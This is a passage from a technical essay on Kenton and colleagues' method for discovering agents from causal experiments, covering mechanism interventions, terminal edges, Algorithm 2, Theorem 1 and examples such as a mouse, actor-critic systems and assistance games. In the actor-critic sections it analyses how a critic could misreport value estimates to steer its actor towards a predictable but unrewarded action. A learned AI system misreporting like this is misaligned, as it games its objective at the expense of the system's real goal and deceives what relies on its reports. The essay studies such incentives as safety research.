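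Eberhardt and colleagues assume that there are no loops, no unmeasured common causes and no selection bias. They also assume faithfulness, which means that variables are independent only where the graph implies it. Faithfulness is doubtful when something in the system exercises control. For example, a good thermostat keeps a room at the same temperature whatever the weather, so the room's temperature is independent of the weather in the data even though the weather affects it.

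With loops, graphs that connect different pairs of variables can imply the same independences, so the result no longer applies. Forré and Mooij (2018), in *Constraint-based Causal Discovery for Non-Linear Structural Causal Models with Cycles*, presented what they believed was the first algorithm to handle loops, non-linear equations, unmeasured common causes and several sets of experimental data together. It tests many pairs for independence, weights each result by its strength, and searches for the graph that conflicts with the least evidence. It needs its own version of faithfulness, because in a non-linear loop two variables can stay dependent even when the usual graphical rule implies that they are independent. It also assumes that there is no selection bias and that the equations around each loop are compatible. (They compare a loop that breaks this last condition to gears that each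 fit their neighbours but cannot turn together.)

Tests of the algorithm used 300 simulated systems, each with five observed variables and two hidden ones, and 10,000 samples for each intervention. The algorithm recovered more of the arrows as the number of interventions rose. Computing limits restricted the tests to five observed variables, one fewer than the mouse's mechanised graph has. Sample size is a bigger obstacle for agents. Each sample of a decision rule requires a complete period of learning, so 10,000 samples would mean training 10,000 agents for every intervention.

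Later work reduces the number of experiments. *A Unified Experiment Design Approach for Cyclic and Acyclic Causal Models* (2022) gives a method whose worst-case number of experiments is within an additive logarithmic term of the optimum, but it leaves unmeasured common causes and other types of intervention as open problems. *Near-Optimal Experiment Design in Linear non-Gaussian Cyclic Models* (2025) assumes linear equations, which suit decision rules badly because an agent's best choice can change abruptly. As the cheese moves to the left, the mouse's best choice jumps from right to left when q passes one half. *SCOUT* (2026) suits mechanism experiments better, since it handles loops under soft interventions when the experimenter does not know which variables the interventions changed.

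### Judging "no change" from a finite sample

The leave-one-out procedure tests whether two distributions are exactly equal. Measured frequencies are almost never exactly equal, so the experimenter has to decide how large a difference counts as a change.

A lenient threshold produces false arrows. Testing for an arrow between two of the mouse's binary variables can take 64 comparisons, and the procedure draws the arrow if any one of them shows a difference. If the variables are noisy and each comparison independently has a 5% chance of a false alarm, the chance of drawing an arrow that does not exist is 1 − 0.95⁶⁴, or about 96%. Dividing the 5% threshold by 64 reduces the overall risk to about 5%, but each comparison then needs a little over twice as many trips to detect a real change equally often.

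A strict threshold or a small sample misses real arrows. Suppose a change in the ice shifts a mouse's probability of going right from 0.50 to 0.55. With 400 trips under each condition and a 5% threshold, the experimenter would miss the shift about 70% of the time. Detecting it 80% of the time would take nearly 1,600 trips per condition. Finding no significant difference is weak evidence that an arrow is absent. A better approach is to decide in advance the smallest change that would matter, and to leave an arrow out only if the data rule out changes of that size.

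For a trained policy, the comparison also has to allow for differences between training runs. Even in the mouse example, training five policies for each of the 16 combinations of X̃ and Ũ requires 80 runs.

### Whether the procedure is practical

A sceptic may doubt that causal discovery works at all in noisy systems with many variables, where it relies on huge numbers of independence tests. This objection applies most directly to the procedures that use fewer experiments. Leave-one-out discovery does not need to infer arrows from patterns of conditional independence, but it instead requires an enormous number of experiments, each with its own sampling error.

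When Algon asked how demanding the method was, Everitt replied that the work's main value was to clarify concepts such as agency and incentive, and that the existence of practical algorithms was "almost irrelevant". That is a reasonable defence of the definition, because a modeller can use it to understand what an arrow means without running the experiment. It is a weaker defence of his and his co-authors' hope of inferring game graphs automatically. For demanding cases, Kenton suggested merging variables. He expected this to preserve whether a system contains any agency, though not the number of agents, but he had no results to support it.

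Kenton and colleagues work out by reasoning what the algorithms would return for each of their examples. They don't report running the algorithms on a simulated or real system.

*Learning Implicit Causal World Models from Multi-Agent Demonstrations* (Ghosh, 2026) addresses part of the problem. Ghosh recorded simulated agents that had to open doors in order, navigate without colliding, or pass each other in a narrow corridor, and replaced a varying share of their actions with random ones. The recovered graph came closer to the true one as the share of random actions grew, including with three and four agents in the navigation task. But too much randomness could break up the cooperation the experiment was meant to record, most visibly in the corridor. The graphs also describe how the environment responds to actions. Ghosh never let the agents relearn in a changed environment, so the experiments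 don't test whether anyone can recover the arrows into a decision rule.

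## Labelling decisions, objectives and agents

Two arrows point into the mouse's decision rule, but only the one from the cheese distribution is terminal, meaning it marks something the mouse values for its own sake. Kenton and colleagues identify terminal arrows by checking whether a rule still adapts after they remove the effects of certain variables. The results determine which nodes are decisions, which are utilities and which agent each belongs to.

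### Cutting a variable off from its effects

To cut a variable off from its effects, the experimenter makes each of its children (the variables it directly affects) ignore it. Kenton and colleagues call a change of this kind a structural mechanism intervention. Setting Ṽ to ṽ is structural if V then no longer depends on its direct causes among the object-level variables:

P(V | direct causes of V, do(Ṽ = ṽ)) = P(V | do(Ṽ = ṽ)).

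Putting cheese in both squares on every trip is structural for U, because the mouse then finds cheese wherever it ends up. Carrying the mouse to the right-hand square on every trip, whatever it chose, is structural for X. The experimenter has to change the mechanisms rather than single runs, so that the agent can adapt.

An arrow W̃ → Ṽ found by leave-one-out discovery is terminal if it passes two tests. Kenton and colleagues don't name these tests, but "value test" and "purpose test" describe what they are for.

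1. Value test: make W's children ignore W. Ṽ must still respond to W̃ under at least one setting of the other mechanisms.
2. Purpose test: make V's children ignore V. Ṽ must not respond to W̃ under any setting of the other mechanisms.

The value test rules out variables that an agent cares about only for their effects. If W is such a variable, the agent has no reason to respond to W̃ once W no longer affects other variables.

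The purpose test rules out mechanisms that respond for reasons other than the effects of the variable they govern. Kenton and colleagues give the example of a content recommender that aims to maximise the clicks predicted by a model of the user. If the designers fitted that model to past clicks, a change in how people react to content also changes the predictions, so there is an arrow into the mechanism for predicted clicks. But the fitted model would change in the same way even if nothing used its predictions, so the arrow fails the purpose test and predicted clicks do not count as a decision. Their plain-language summary describes terminal edges roughly, using only the value test, which would not exclude this case.

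The purpose test needs care when W is a child of V, as in the bandit, where the arm X directly affects the reward U. Making X's children ignore X makes U ignore X, so the experimenter can vary Ũ only among mechanisms that treat both arms alike. For example, both arms could pay out with probability 0.2 and then both with probability 0.8. The earlier program, which stays with an arm that paid and otherwise switches, plays arm A half the time in either case. Its rule doesn't respond to the change, so the arrow passes the test. The published definition does not mention this overlap, but it is hard to see how else to follow both instructions at once.

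### The two tests on the mouse

The mouse's expected gain from choosing right instead of left is (2p − 1)(2q − 1), where p describes the ice and q the cheese. Setting p to one half makes X independent of D, because the mouse is then equally likely to land on either side whatever it chooses. Setting q to one half makes U independent of X, because the mouse is then equally likely to find cheese on either side. As before, the mouse goes right when its expected gain is zero.

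| Arrow and test | p | q | Gain from choosing right | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ũ → D̃, value test | 0.75 | 0.9, then 0.1 | 0.40, then −0.40 | right, then left |
| Ũ → D̃, purpose test | 0.5 | 0.9, then 0.1 | 0 both times | right both times |
| X̃ → D̃, leave-one-out test | 0.75, then 0.25 | 0.9 | 0.40, then −0.40 | right, then left |
| X̃ → D̃, value test | 0.75, then 0.25 | 0.5 | 0 both times | right both times |

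U has no children, so the value test for Ũ → D̃ requires no cut. The arrow passes this test because the mouse switches sides when the cheese moves. The mouse stops responding to the cheese once its choice no longer affects where it ends up, so the arrow also passes the second test and is terminal.

When the mouse's position does not affect whether it finds cheese, the mouse ignores the ice. The arrow X̃ → D̃ therefore fails the value test, so it is not terminal and the purpose test is unnecessary.

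Setting p to exactly one half is difficult in practice. At p = 0.51 and q = 0.9, choosing right is still better by 0.016, and moving the cheese so that q = 0.1 makes left better by the same amount. A perfect optimiser would switch sides, so the arrow from the cheese would seem to fail the purpose test. Carrying the mouse to the same square every time avoids this problem.

The experimenter can work out which arrows are terminal without new experiments, because leave-one-out discovery has already recorded the mouse's rule under every combination of ice and cheese mechanisms. Among the 16 deterministic combinations, those with cheese in both squares or neither cut X off from U, and those in which the mouse always lands on the same side cut D off from X. The mouse goes right in every combination that makes either cut.

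Sampling errors have worse consequences here, though, because a false alarm in the purpose test removes a terminal edge, and possibly an agent with it, rather than adding a false arrow. The test involves 12 comparisons, since there are two deterministic ways to make X ignore D and six pairs of cheese mechanisms to compare under each. If each comparison independently has a 5% chance of a false alarm, the chance of at least one is 1 − 0.95¹², or about 46%. The mouse's decision would then be mislabelled as a chance variable. The same error would occur if the mouse wandered between sides whenever its choice made no difference.

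### From terminal edges to a game graph

Kenton and colleagues' Algorithm 2 turns the mechanised graph into a game graph as follows:

1. For every terminal edge W̃ → Ṽ, label V a decision and W a utility.
2. Label every remaining object-level variable a chance variable.
3. Give decisions and utilities the same colour if a chain of terminal edges, followed in either direction, links their mechanisms. Each colour stands for one agent.

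The algorithm then drops the mechanisms and keeps the arrows between object-level variables. The mouse's only terminal edge is Ũ → D̃, so it labels D a decision, U a utility of the same agent and X a chance variable. The result is the game graph D → X → U.

Each group in step 3 is a connected component of the graph of terminal edges and can contain several decisions. In another of Kenton and colleagues' examples, an agent acts twice, and a human may override either action. Terminal edges run from the mechanism of the single utility to both decision rules, so the algorithm assigns both decisions to the same agent. The way the human overrides the first action also affects the rule for choosing it, but only because overriding it affects the utility, so the algorithm does not label the human's interventions as an objective.

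Grouping decisions by what they aim at can treat opponents as a single agent. In *Causal Foundations of Collective Agency*, Jørgensen, Weichwald and Hammond (2026) imagine two agents, one wanting more bicycles in the world and the other fewer. If the graph has a single variable for the number of bicycles and both agents can affect it, terminal edges run from its mechanism to both decision rules, so Algorithm 2 would give both agents' decisions the same colour.

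Giving each opponent a separate utility variable would avoid this, but one variable would be the negative of the other, so the experimenter could not set them independently. Jørgensen and colleagues therefore define a utility as a function of the variables in the graph instead of as a node. Their example also shows that a utility label identifies what an agent cares about, but not whether the agent wants more or less of it. A mouse that hated cheese would choose the opposite side from a hungry one in every informative experiment, and Algorithm 2 would produce the same graph for both. Only the decision rules that the experimenter measured to build the graph would differ.

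### A chain with no agent

Kenton and colleagues also consider a chain X → Y → Z in which nobody chooses anything. Y depends on X and Z depends on Y, but no mechanism responds to another, so the mechanised graph has no arrows between mechanisms and no terminal edges. Algorithm 2 labels all three variables as chance, and the result is an ordinary causal graph.

The clockwork mouse with jammed steering is a system of this kind, because its rule is to go right under all 16 combinations of ice and cheese. Its graph therefore has three chance variables, whereas the live mouse's graph has a decision, a chance variable and a utility.

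Jørgensen and colleagues point out that any mechanism is optimal for a utility that never varies. The clockwork mouse could therefore still be described as an agent, since going right is optimal if its utility is zero whatever happens. This description yields no false predictions, but no informative ones either. To exclude such cases, they call an agent non-trivial only if its behaviour differs between at least two settings of the other mechanisms.

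This condition excludes the clockwork mouse but admits more systems than Kenton and colleagues' tests do. The model that predicts clicks behaves differently when its users change, and every response is optimal for a constant utility, so the model would count as a non-trivial agent with that utility. The purpose test excludes the model because its response doesn't depend on the effects of its predictions.

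### Two agents in an actor-critic system

Actor-critic systems are reinforcement-learning systems with two parts. The critic estimates how much reward each action will bring, and the actor uses these estimates to choose actions. Kenton and colleagues model a single step of such a system, and Jørgensen and colleagues write out its equations for two actions and two states.

| Variable | Meaning | Direct causes |
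|---|---|---|
| A | the actor's action, 0 or 1 | none |
| S | the resulting state, 0 or 1 | A |
| R | the reward, 0 or 1 | S |
| Q | the critic's estimates (Q₀, Q₁), one for each action | none |
| Y | the critic's estimate for the action taken | A, Q |
| W | the critic's score, −(R − Y)² | R, Y |

The actor chooses its action to maximise Y, and the critic chooses its estimates to maximise W. The actor's rule adapts to the critic's rule, so there is an arrow Q̃ → Ã between mechanisms. There is no arrow Q → A, because the actor doesn't read a new estimate on each run.

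To see what the critic's best estimate is, suppose the action taken brings a reward with probability m and the critic's estimate for it is e. The critic's expected score is

−m(1 − e)² − (1 − m)e² = −(e − m)² − m(1 − m).

Only the first term on the right depends on e, and it is largest when e = m. The critic therefore does best by reporting the true probability of reward. If s is the probability that an action leads to state 1, and r₀ and r₁ are the probabilities of reward in states 0 and 1, the best estimate for that action is r₀(1 − s) + r₁s.

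Suppose the state always equals the action and only state 1 brings a reward. An accurate critic estimates the values of actions 0 and 1 as (0, 1), and the actor takes action 1. The experimenter then inverts the state mechanism, so that action 1 leads to state 0 and action 0 leads to state 1. If the actor and critic can both adapt and the critic stays accurate about both actions, its estimates become (1, 0) and the actor switches to action 0. Because the actor's and critic's rules have both changed, the experimenter holds one fixed at a time.

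With the actor fixed to action 1, inverting the state mechanism lowers both the reward and the critic's estimate for action 1 from 1 to 0, which gives the arrow S̃ → Q̃. With the critic fixed at (0, 1), the actor gets Y = 1 from action 1 and Y = 0 from action 0, whichever state each action leads to. It therefore keeps taking action 1, so there is no arrow S̃ → Ã, and the state mechanism influences the actor only through the critic.

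### What the critic reports about actions never taken

While the actor is fixed to action 1, the critic's score depends only on Q₁, so an accurate Q₀ does not improve it. Therefore, only the change in Q₁ is evidence of the arrow S̃ → Q̃.

Jørgensen and colleagues' equations avoid this indifference by making the critic accurate about both actions, whatever the actor does. If the critic learned only about the action taken, then after the inversion it would lower Q₁ to 0 and might leave Q₀ at 0 too. An actor that takes action 1 whenever the estimates are equal would then never discover that action 0 brings a reward. If the actor sometimes tried action 0, the critic's score would depend on both estimates.

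The indifference can also add an arrow. Suppose both actions always bring a reward, and the critic outputs 0 for any action that the actor never takes. It outputs (0, 1) if the actor always takes action 1 and (1, 0) if the actor always takes action 0, so the leave-one-out test finds Ã → Q̃. A critic that is accurate about both actions outputs (1, 1) in either case, so the test finds no such arrow. The extra arrow is not terminal, so it does not change the labels.

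### Finding the two objectives

The experimenter can now test which arrows into the two decision rules are terminal. To test the arrows from Ỹ and W̃, the experimenter changes how the two objectives work. One change makes Y the critic's estimate for the action the actor did not take. Another makes W reward closeness to 1 − R instead of R. In the table, the critic reports (0, 1) when the actor is free to adapt, and the actor takes action 1 when the critic is free to adapt.

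| Arrow | Value test | Purpose test | Terminal? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ỹ → Ã | W ignores Y; the actor still moves from action 1 to 0 | S and Y ignore A; no response | yes |
| Q̃ → Ã | Y ignores Q; no response | not needed | no |
| W̃ → Q̃ | W has no children; Q₁ moves from 1 to 0 | Y ignores Q; no response | yes |
| Ỹ → Q̃ | W ignores Y; no response | not needed | no |
| S̃ → Q̃ | R ignores S; no response | not needed | no |
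| R̃ → Q̃ | W ignores R; no response | not needed | no |

The terminal edges are Ỹ → Ã and W̃ → Q̃, so Algorithm 2 labels A and Q as decisions, Y and W as utilities, and S and R as chance variables. No terminal edge connects A or Y to Q or W, so the algorithm finds two agents. Y, the critic's estimate for the action taken, belongs to the actor alone because it is the actor's objective but only a means for the critic. The reward is not either agent's objective.

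The two objectives can conflict. Suppose action 0 never brings a reward and action 1 brings one with probability 0.8. An accurate critic reports (0, 0.8), the actor takes action 1, and the critic's expected score is −0.8 × 0.2 = −0.16. If the critic reported (0.1, 0) instead, the actor would take action 0 and the critic's score would be −0.01. The critic scores higher by steering the actor towards the more predictable action, but the system then gets no reward.

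To do this deliberately, a critic would have to anticipate how the actor responds to its estimates. Jørgensen and colleagues call choosing in this way "first mover rationality", though they don't apply it to this example. Kenton and colleagues assume that each agent takes the other's rule as given. On that assumption, the critic has no reason to misreport the value of the action taken.

### Leaving the actor out

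A wrong label in this system can lead to a wrong conclusion about safety. In 2019 the AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano privately questioned whether game graphs reliably show what a system has an incentive to influence. Kenton and colleagues write that his doubt came from a seemingly reasonable diagram of the actor-critic system in which the critic is the only agent and A is a chance variable.

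Analysts of such diagrams use a graphical rule that Everitt and co-authors published in 2021. An agent can have an incentive to control a variable as a means to its objective only if the variable lies on a directed path from the agent's decision to its utility. In the single-agent diagram, no directed path from Q to W passes through S or R, so the rule implies that the system is not trying to influence the state or the reward. Kenton and colleagues consider this conclusion wrong because, in practice, the system does try to influence both.

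The error comes from treating A as a chance variable, which leaves the actor's rule fixed. In the real system, changing the critic's estimates from (0, 1) to (1, 0) switches the actor from action 1 to action 0, which changes the state. The critic would have no influence on the state if the actor took action 1 whatever the critic reported. The diagram also wrongly implies that, when the state mechanism is inverted, the actor will keep taking action 1 and the reward will fall to 0. With a critic that is accurate about both actions, the actor switches to action 0 and the reward stays at 1. Algorithm 2 avoids the error because it labels A a decision based on the terminal edge Ỹ → Ã.

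Even with the labels corrected, applying the 2021 rule to each agent separately gives the wrong conclusion about incentives. In the two-agent graph, no path from A to Y or from Q to W passes through the state or the reward, so the rule would still suggest that neither agent has an incentive to influence them. Kenton and colleagues respond that the rule is only for graphs with one agent, and that a version for several agents would have to capture the combined influence of the actor and critic. Jørgensen and colleagues instead prove that a coarser model can treat the two as a single agent that maximises the reward.

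## When the inferred graph is guaranteed to be correct

The labels were correct for the mouse and the actor-critic system, but two examples don't show that they always will be. Kenton and colleagues claim that, under fairly mild conditions, Algorithm 2 finds every decision, though it may also label other variables as decisions. They also claim, in Theorem 1, that it recovers the whole game graph without error under five stronger assumptions. Both claims apply to exact probability distributions, so sampling error is an additional problem.

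### Conditions for finding every decision

According to Kenton and colleagues, Algorithm 2 finds a decision D if four conditions hold:

1. The model includes the agent's utility U, or a variable on a directed path from D to U.
2. That variable matters enough to the agent for its mechanism to shape what the agent does.
3. The experimenter can make mechanism interventions that change the agent's best policy for controlling that variable.
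4. The experimenter makes those changes in a way that lets the agent respond.

Each condition can fail for the mouse. If D is the only variable in the model, the experimenter has nothing else to vary. Adding the mouse's position is enough for the algorithm to find the decision, although it then labels the position as the utility. A mouse that has just eaten may not care where the cheese is. If, under every available setting, the mouse lands where it aimed at least 75% of the time and the cheese is on the right at least 60% of the time, going right is always best, so a live mouse behaves exactly like the clockwork one. A mouse that gets only one trip cannot learn that anything has changed.

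The four conditions are not enough for the algorithm to find every decision. An agent's rule must also stay the same when its choice doesn't affect its utility, a requirement that Kenton and colleagues add only for Theorem 1. Suppose a mouse keeps turning towards the cheese out of habit, even when the experimenter carries it to the same square on every trip. Turning doesn't reduce its expected utility, so the mouse is still maximising utility and meets all four conditions. But its rule responds to the cheese distribution even when its choice has no effect, so the arrow from that distribution fails the purpose test and the algorithm misses the decision.

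False positives arise because the four conditions place no restriction on variables that nobody controls. For example, a technician could wire a clockwork mouse's steering to the cheese dispenser so that the mouse turns to the side where the cheese usually is, as long as steering affects where it lands. If the mouse lands on the same side regardless of steering, or if there is cheese in both squares or neither, it turns right. The mouse responds to the cheese but stops responding once its steering has no effect, so the arrow from the cheese is terminal. It responds to the ice only when its position affects whether it finds cheese, so the arrow from the ice is not terminal. The algorithm therefore returns the same graph as for a live mouse, with a decision and a utility.

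However, the tests check only whether a rule responds, not whether the response helps. The wired mouse does not pursue cheese. On ice that always carries it to the opposite side, it still turns towards the cheese and misses every time, whereas a live mouse would learn to aim away from the cheese.

### The five assumptions of Theorem 1

Theorem 1 concerns a system whose decisions, utilities and agents already have true labels, which the experimenter does not know. It states that the algorithms recover those labels if five assumptions hold. Kenton and colleagues number the assumptions, but short names make them easier to follow:

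1. Connection: link each decision to every utility of the same agent that it affects along a path avoiding that agent's other utilities. These links must join all of an agent's decisions and utilities into one group, with at least one of each, and must not join the groups of different agents.
2. Best response: whatever mechanisms the experimenter sets, every agent maximises its expected utility in every situation where it might have to decide, including situations that never come up. Game theorists call the result a subgame perfect equilibrium.
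3. Tie-breaking: each agent has a fixed order of preference over decision rules and, among equally good rules, picks the one that comes first.
4. Terminal edges: only decisions have mechanisms with incoming terminal edges.
5. Full control: the experimenter can make any variable depend on its direct causes through any deterministic function, or set it to any constant if it has no direct causes.

An appendix adds that the model's equations must have exactly one solution under every intervention, which excludes games with several equilibria.

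Kenton and colleagues regard the connection assumption as the most restrictive and the others as more benign. The mouse satisfies it with one group, D and U, and the actor-critic system with two, one for the actor and one for the critic. The assumption fails for a person who chooses a lunch and a pension if each choice has its own objective and neither affects the other's objective. The algorithm would report two agents. Kenton and colleagues accept this because the person could reason about the two choices independently, in which case no experiment could show whether one agent or two had made them.

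The requirement that paths avoid the agent's other utilities is there for a reason. Suppose the right-hand square is warm, and the mouse values warmth at w and cheese at 1. Its position is then a utility as well as a step towards the cheese. If the mouse lands where it aims, its choices are worth:

| | Go right | Go left |
|---|---|---|
| **Cheese on the right** | w + 1 | 0 |
| **Cheese on the left** | w | 1 |

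A mouse with w = 0.5 follows the cheese, and the algorithm finds both objectives. A mouse with w = 2 heads for the warm square wherever the cheese is, so the algorithm labels the cheese a chance variable, although the mouse wants it. Changing the ice does not correct this, because the mouse can affect whether it gets the cheese only by choosing between the warm square and the cold one.

The connection assumption excludes both mice because the only path from the choice to the cheese goes through the warmth. The algorithm still infers the correct graph for the first mouse, so the assumption, though sufficient for a correct graph, is not necessary.

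### How the proof uses them

Kenton and colleagues begin with the arrows between object-level variables. Leave-one-out discovery finds these arrows, including those into decisions, because an experimenter with full control can impose a rule that uses everything the agent observes.

The argument for the labels applies to any decision D. By the connection assumption, D affects some utility U of the same agent along a path that avoids the agent's other utilities. Full control lets the experimenter make each variable on the path, including any other agent's decision, copy the one before it, so that U equals D, and make everything else ignore D. By the best-response assumption, the agent chooses D = 1. The experimenter then inverts U's mechanism, so that U is 1 when D is 0, and the agent switches to D = 0. The agent makes the same choices when U is cut off from its own effects, so the arrow Ũ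 → D̃ passes the value test.

Next the experimenter cuts D off from its children, so every decision rule has the same expected utility. By the tie-breaking assumption, the agent stays with the first rule in its order however U's mechanism changes, so the arrow also passes the purpose test. The arrow is therefore terminal, and Algorithm 2 labels D a decision and U a utility. The connection assumption also guarantees that every utility has a decision that affects it in this way, so by the same argument Algorithm 2 finds every utility.

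It remains to show that no other variable receives either label. For decisions, this follows from the terminal-edge assumption. For utilities, suppose W is not a utility but an arrow W̃ → Ṽ is terminal. By the terminal-edge assumption, V is a decision. The agent maximises expected utility and breaks ties in a fixed order, so its rule can change only if changing W̃ alters the expected utility of some rule. But the experimenter has fixed every other mechanism and cut W off from its children, so changing W̃ can affect only W. Since W is not a utility, no rule's expected utility changes. The agent's rule therefore cannot change, and the arrow cannot be terminal.

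This step needs care when the agent observes W. Suppose a lamp's colour signals where the cheese is on each trip, and the model includes both the colour and the cheese's location. If the experimenter swaps the meaning of the colours, the mouse learns to read them the other way round, so its decision rule responds to the lamp's mechanism. The lamp's only child is the mouse's decision, so cutting the lamp off from its children means imposing a decision rule that ignores the lamp. An imposed rule cannot respond to anything, so the arrow from the lamp's mechanism to the mouse's rule correctly fails the value test. If the experimenter cut off every child except the decision under study, the arrow would pass both tests, and the experimenter would wrongly conclude that the mouse values the lamp's colour for its own sake.

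The last step is to check the colours. The terminal edges run from each agent's utilities to that agent's own decisions. By the connection assumption, these edges join each agent's variables into one connected group, separate from other agents' variables, so each agent gets a single colour of its own.

| What the proof has to show | Assumptions it uses |
|---|---|
| The arrows between object-level variables are correct | full control |
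| Every decision gets the decision label | connection, best response, tie-breaking, full control |
| No other variable gets the decision label | terminal edges |
| Every utility gets the utility label | connection, best response, tie-breaking, full control |
| No other variable gets the utility label | best response, tie-breaking, terminal edges |
| Each agent gets its own colour | connection, given correct labels |

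### Whether the terminal-edge assumption assumes the conclusion

Algorithm 2 labels V a decision exactly when Ṽ has an incoming terminal edge. The theorem assumes that only decisions have such edges, which is equivalent to assuming that the algorithm never mislabels anything as a decision. The wired mouse violates this assumption, so the theorem does not cover it.

Kenton and colleagues present the assumption as a weak form of the principle of independent causal mechanisms. It is weaker than that principle because it lets the mechanism of a chance or utility variable respond to other mechanisms, as the fitted model of clicks does, as long as the response is not terminal. The assumption is also plausible for most physical processes. A mechanism rarely responds to a change downstream and stops responding once it has no influence there, unless someone designed, trained or selected it to do so,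 as the technician did with the wired mouse.

One could also remove the assumption by defining a decision as any variable whose mechanism has an incoming terminal edge, which would make false positives impossible. This would fit Kenton and colleagues' rough definition of agents. But the wired mouse would then count as an agent, even though it runs away from its supposed objective on the reversed ice, and it would violate the best-response assumption instead.

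Theorem 1 is more informative about the other labels. Given that the terminal edges point only at decisions, it shows that the algorithm finds every decision, identifies the variables that agents value for their own sake, and groups them correctly. None of these results follows from the terminal-edge assumption alone.

*Measuring Goal-Directedness* (2024) criticises two other things the method takes for granted. It objects that Kenton and colleagues never define what makes a variable a mechanism. Someone can write essentially the same causal model with or without mechanism variables, and the algorithm then finds an agent in only one version. It also objects to the assumption that some variables in the model represent agents' utilities. Its alternative is defined on ordinary causal models and measures degrees of goal-directedness.

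The objection about mechanisms is close to the one Ryan Carey raised, and it applies to both of Kenton and colleagues' claims. The objection about utilities is stronger against Theorem 1, which requires the model to include a utility for every agent. But a variable on the path to the utility is enough to identify a decision.

### Two agents with one objective

Kenton and colleagues give two examples that break the connection assumption. In an assistance game, a human and a robot share a utility U. The human makes two decisions, H₁ and H₂, knowing their own preference. The robot doesn't know this preference and makes two decisions, R₁ and R₂, after observing what the human does. All four decisions affect U.

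Terminal edges from Ũ link all four decision rules in one group, so Algorithm 2 gives the four decisions the same colour and identifies a single agent. The arrows, decisions and utility are correct, and Kenton and colleagues think the mechanised graph is too. The mistake occurs only in the last step, when the algorithm assigns decisions to agents.

No colouring rule could fix this from the same measurements without a further assumption. A single agent could make all four decisions but forget the preference at R₁ and R₂. With every other rule fixed, the best rule at each decision is the same for this forgetful agent as for the human and the robot, so leave-one-out discovery records the same distributions in both cases. The forgetful agent satisfies the connection assumption, and a single colour is correct for it.

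Leaving several rules free at once would sometimes distinguish a single planner from two separate agents. In a one-round example, the human wants tea or coffee with equal probability and points left or right, and the robot then brings a drink. A single planner would choose a code that links each direction to a drink, so the robot would always bring the right one. Two separate agents might get stuck with the human pointing at random and the robot always bringing tea, which is right half the time, because neither can do better by changing only its own rule. But if the two agents do find a code, they again look like a single planner.

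Kenton and colleagues suggest separating the agents with a condition based on sufficient recall, which they take from a 2008 paper by Milch and Koller. A game has sufficient recall if the arrows among each agent's own decision rules form no loops. In the drinks example, the human's best way of pointing and the robot's best way of reading the gesture depend on each other, so the two decision rules form a loop and can't belong to one agent with sufficient recall. An agent that remembered the preference would bring the right drink regardless of its earlier gesture.

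The condition in effect rules out forgetful agents, which leaves some cases unresolved. If the robot could also see the human's preference, its best drink would not depend on how the human points, so the loop would disappear and the algorithm would again merge the pair. The condition also permits too many answers. A single decision rule cannot form a loop with itself, so four agents with one decision each always satisfy the condition. Keeping the human's two decisions together would require another criterion, such as a preference for the fewest agents. Kenton and colleagues leave the details to future work.

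Jørgensen and colleagues avoid the merger by defining agency for one decision rule at a time, relative to a utility function, so two rules that serve the same utility still count separately. To decide whether a group of rules forms a collective agent, they check whether a simpler model with one agent correctly predicts the effects of interventions, rather than asking who owns each decision. This keeps the human separate from the robot, but it also starts by treating the human's own two decisions as separate agents.

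### An agent that gains only through another's response

The other example has two agents, one of which can affect its own utility only by changing how the other behaves. Kenton and colleagues describe it abstractly, but an exam has the same structure. A teacher decides whether to put a question on chapter 5 in the exam (A). A student decides whether to study the chapter (B) without seeing the exam first. Studying lowers the student's utility by 1 but adds 3 if the question comes up, so the student's utility is 3AB − B, where A and B are 1 for yes and 0 for no. The teacher's utility is 1 if the student studies the chapter and 0 otherwise.

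If the teacher includes the question with probability a, studying is worth 3a − 1 to the student, who therefore studies if a is above one third. The teacher gets what they want if they are known for always including the question, but not if they are known for never including it. The exam paper itself does not affect what the student learns, so no directed path runs from A to the teacher's utility. The teacher's rule for setting exams affects the student's rule for studying, which in turn affects what the student learns.

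Leave-one-out discovery fixes the student's rule before it tests the teacher's, so the question can't affect what the student learns. The teacher is therefore indifferent and picks the first rule in their order under every setting. No terminal edge points to the teacher's rule, so Algorithm 2 labels both the exam question and the learning as chance variables, but it identifies the student's decision and utility correctly. The teacher's utility is in the model, but the conditions for finding decisions also require an available intervention that changes the teacher's best policy, and there is none when the student's rule is fixed.

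Kenton and colleagues think the mechanised graph describes this system accurately, since it includes the arrow from Ã to B̃. They note that the best-response and tie-breaking assumptions rule out agents who exploit the route through the other agent's rule. Real teachers do exploit it, and a critic might too, by misreporting values to steer its actor. Kenton and colleagues leave open which agents learn to do this and how to extend Algorithm 2 to find them.

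One possible extension is to leave both rules free. Suppose the experimenter reverses the teacher's objective, perhaps by telling only the teacher that chapter 5 is wrong and that students are better off without it. A teacher who takes the student's response into account will drop the question. To check that this change started with the teacher, the experimenter can repeat the experiment with the exam policy fixed. If the student's rule then stays the same, the student did not cause the change in the teacher's policy. The check would be less conclusive in the actor-critic system, because changing how the reward works shifts the critic's rule even when the actor's is fixed. A shift in the actor's rule may therefore have come through the critic.

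Jørgensen and colleagues define an agent relative to a given notion of rationality, so their definition could cover a teacher of this kind, but they don't provide an experiment for finding one.

### The claim in the journal version

The five assumptions above are from the August 2022 version, whose abstract described an algorithm for discovering agents from empirical data. The work appeared in the journal *Artificial Intelligence* in 2023. The journal abstract, reprinted in *Discovering Agents (Abstract Reprint)* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2024), makes the narrower claim that the algorithm discovers "the presence of agents", "given a set of variables and under certain assumptions".

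The narrower wording fits the assistance game, where the algorithm detects agency but miscounts the agents. But even detecting that agents are present depends on the connection assumption. Suppose two neighbours do each other favours at no loss to themselves, each because the other would otherwise stop. Once the experimenter fixes one neighbour's rule, the other has nothing to gain or lose by helping. Neither rule responds to anything, so the algorithm reports that the system contains no agents.

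## Checking a game graph that was drawn by hand

Researchers usually draw game graphs by hand, and Kenton and colleagues note that they often give little justification. A hand-drawn graph can still be tested, because it implies which mechanisms each decision rule should respond to. Kenton and colleagues' Algorithm 3 works out these implications by turning the game graph into the mechanised graph that experiments should find, which is the reverse of Algorithm 2.

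### Predicting what a decision rule responds to

Algorithm 3 keeps the arrows between object-level variables and gives each variable a mechanism. Then, for every decision D and every other variable V, it uses a test called s-reachability to determine whether to draw Ṽ → D̃:

1. Add a new parent V̂ to V. It stands for V's mechanism.
2. Treat D and everything the agent observes at D as known.
3. Look for an open path from V̂ to any of the agent's utilities that D affects. If there is one, V is s-reachable from D, and the algorithm draws the arrow.

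A path may follow arrows forwards or backwards. A known variable K closes a path that passes through it as → K → or ← K →. The rule is different where two arrows meet, as in → K ←. There the path is open only if K, or something K affects, is known. In symbols, V is s-reachable from D if

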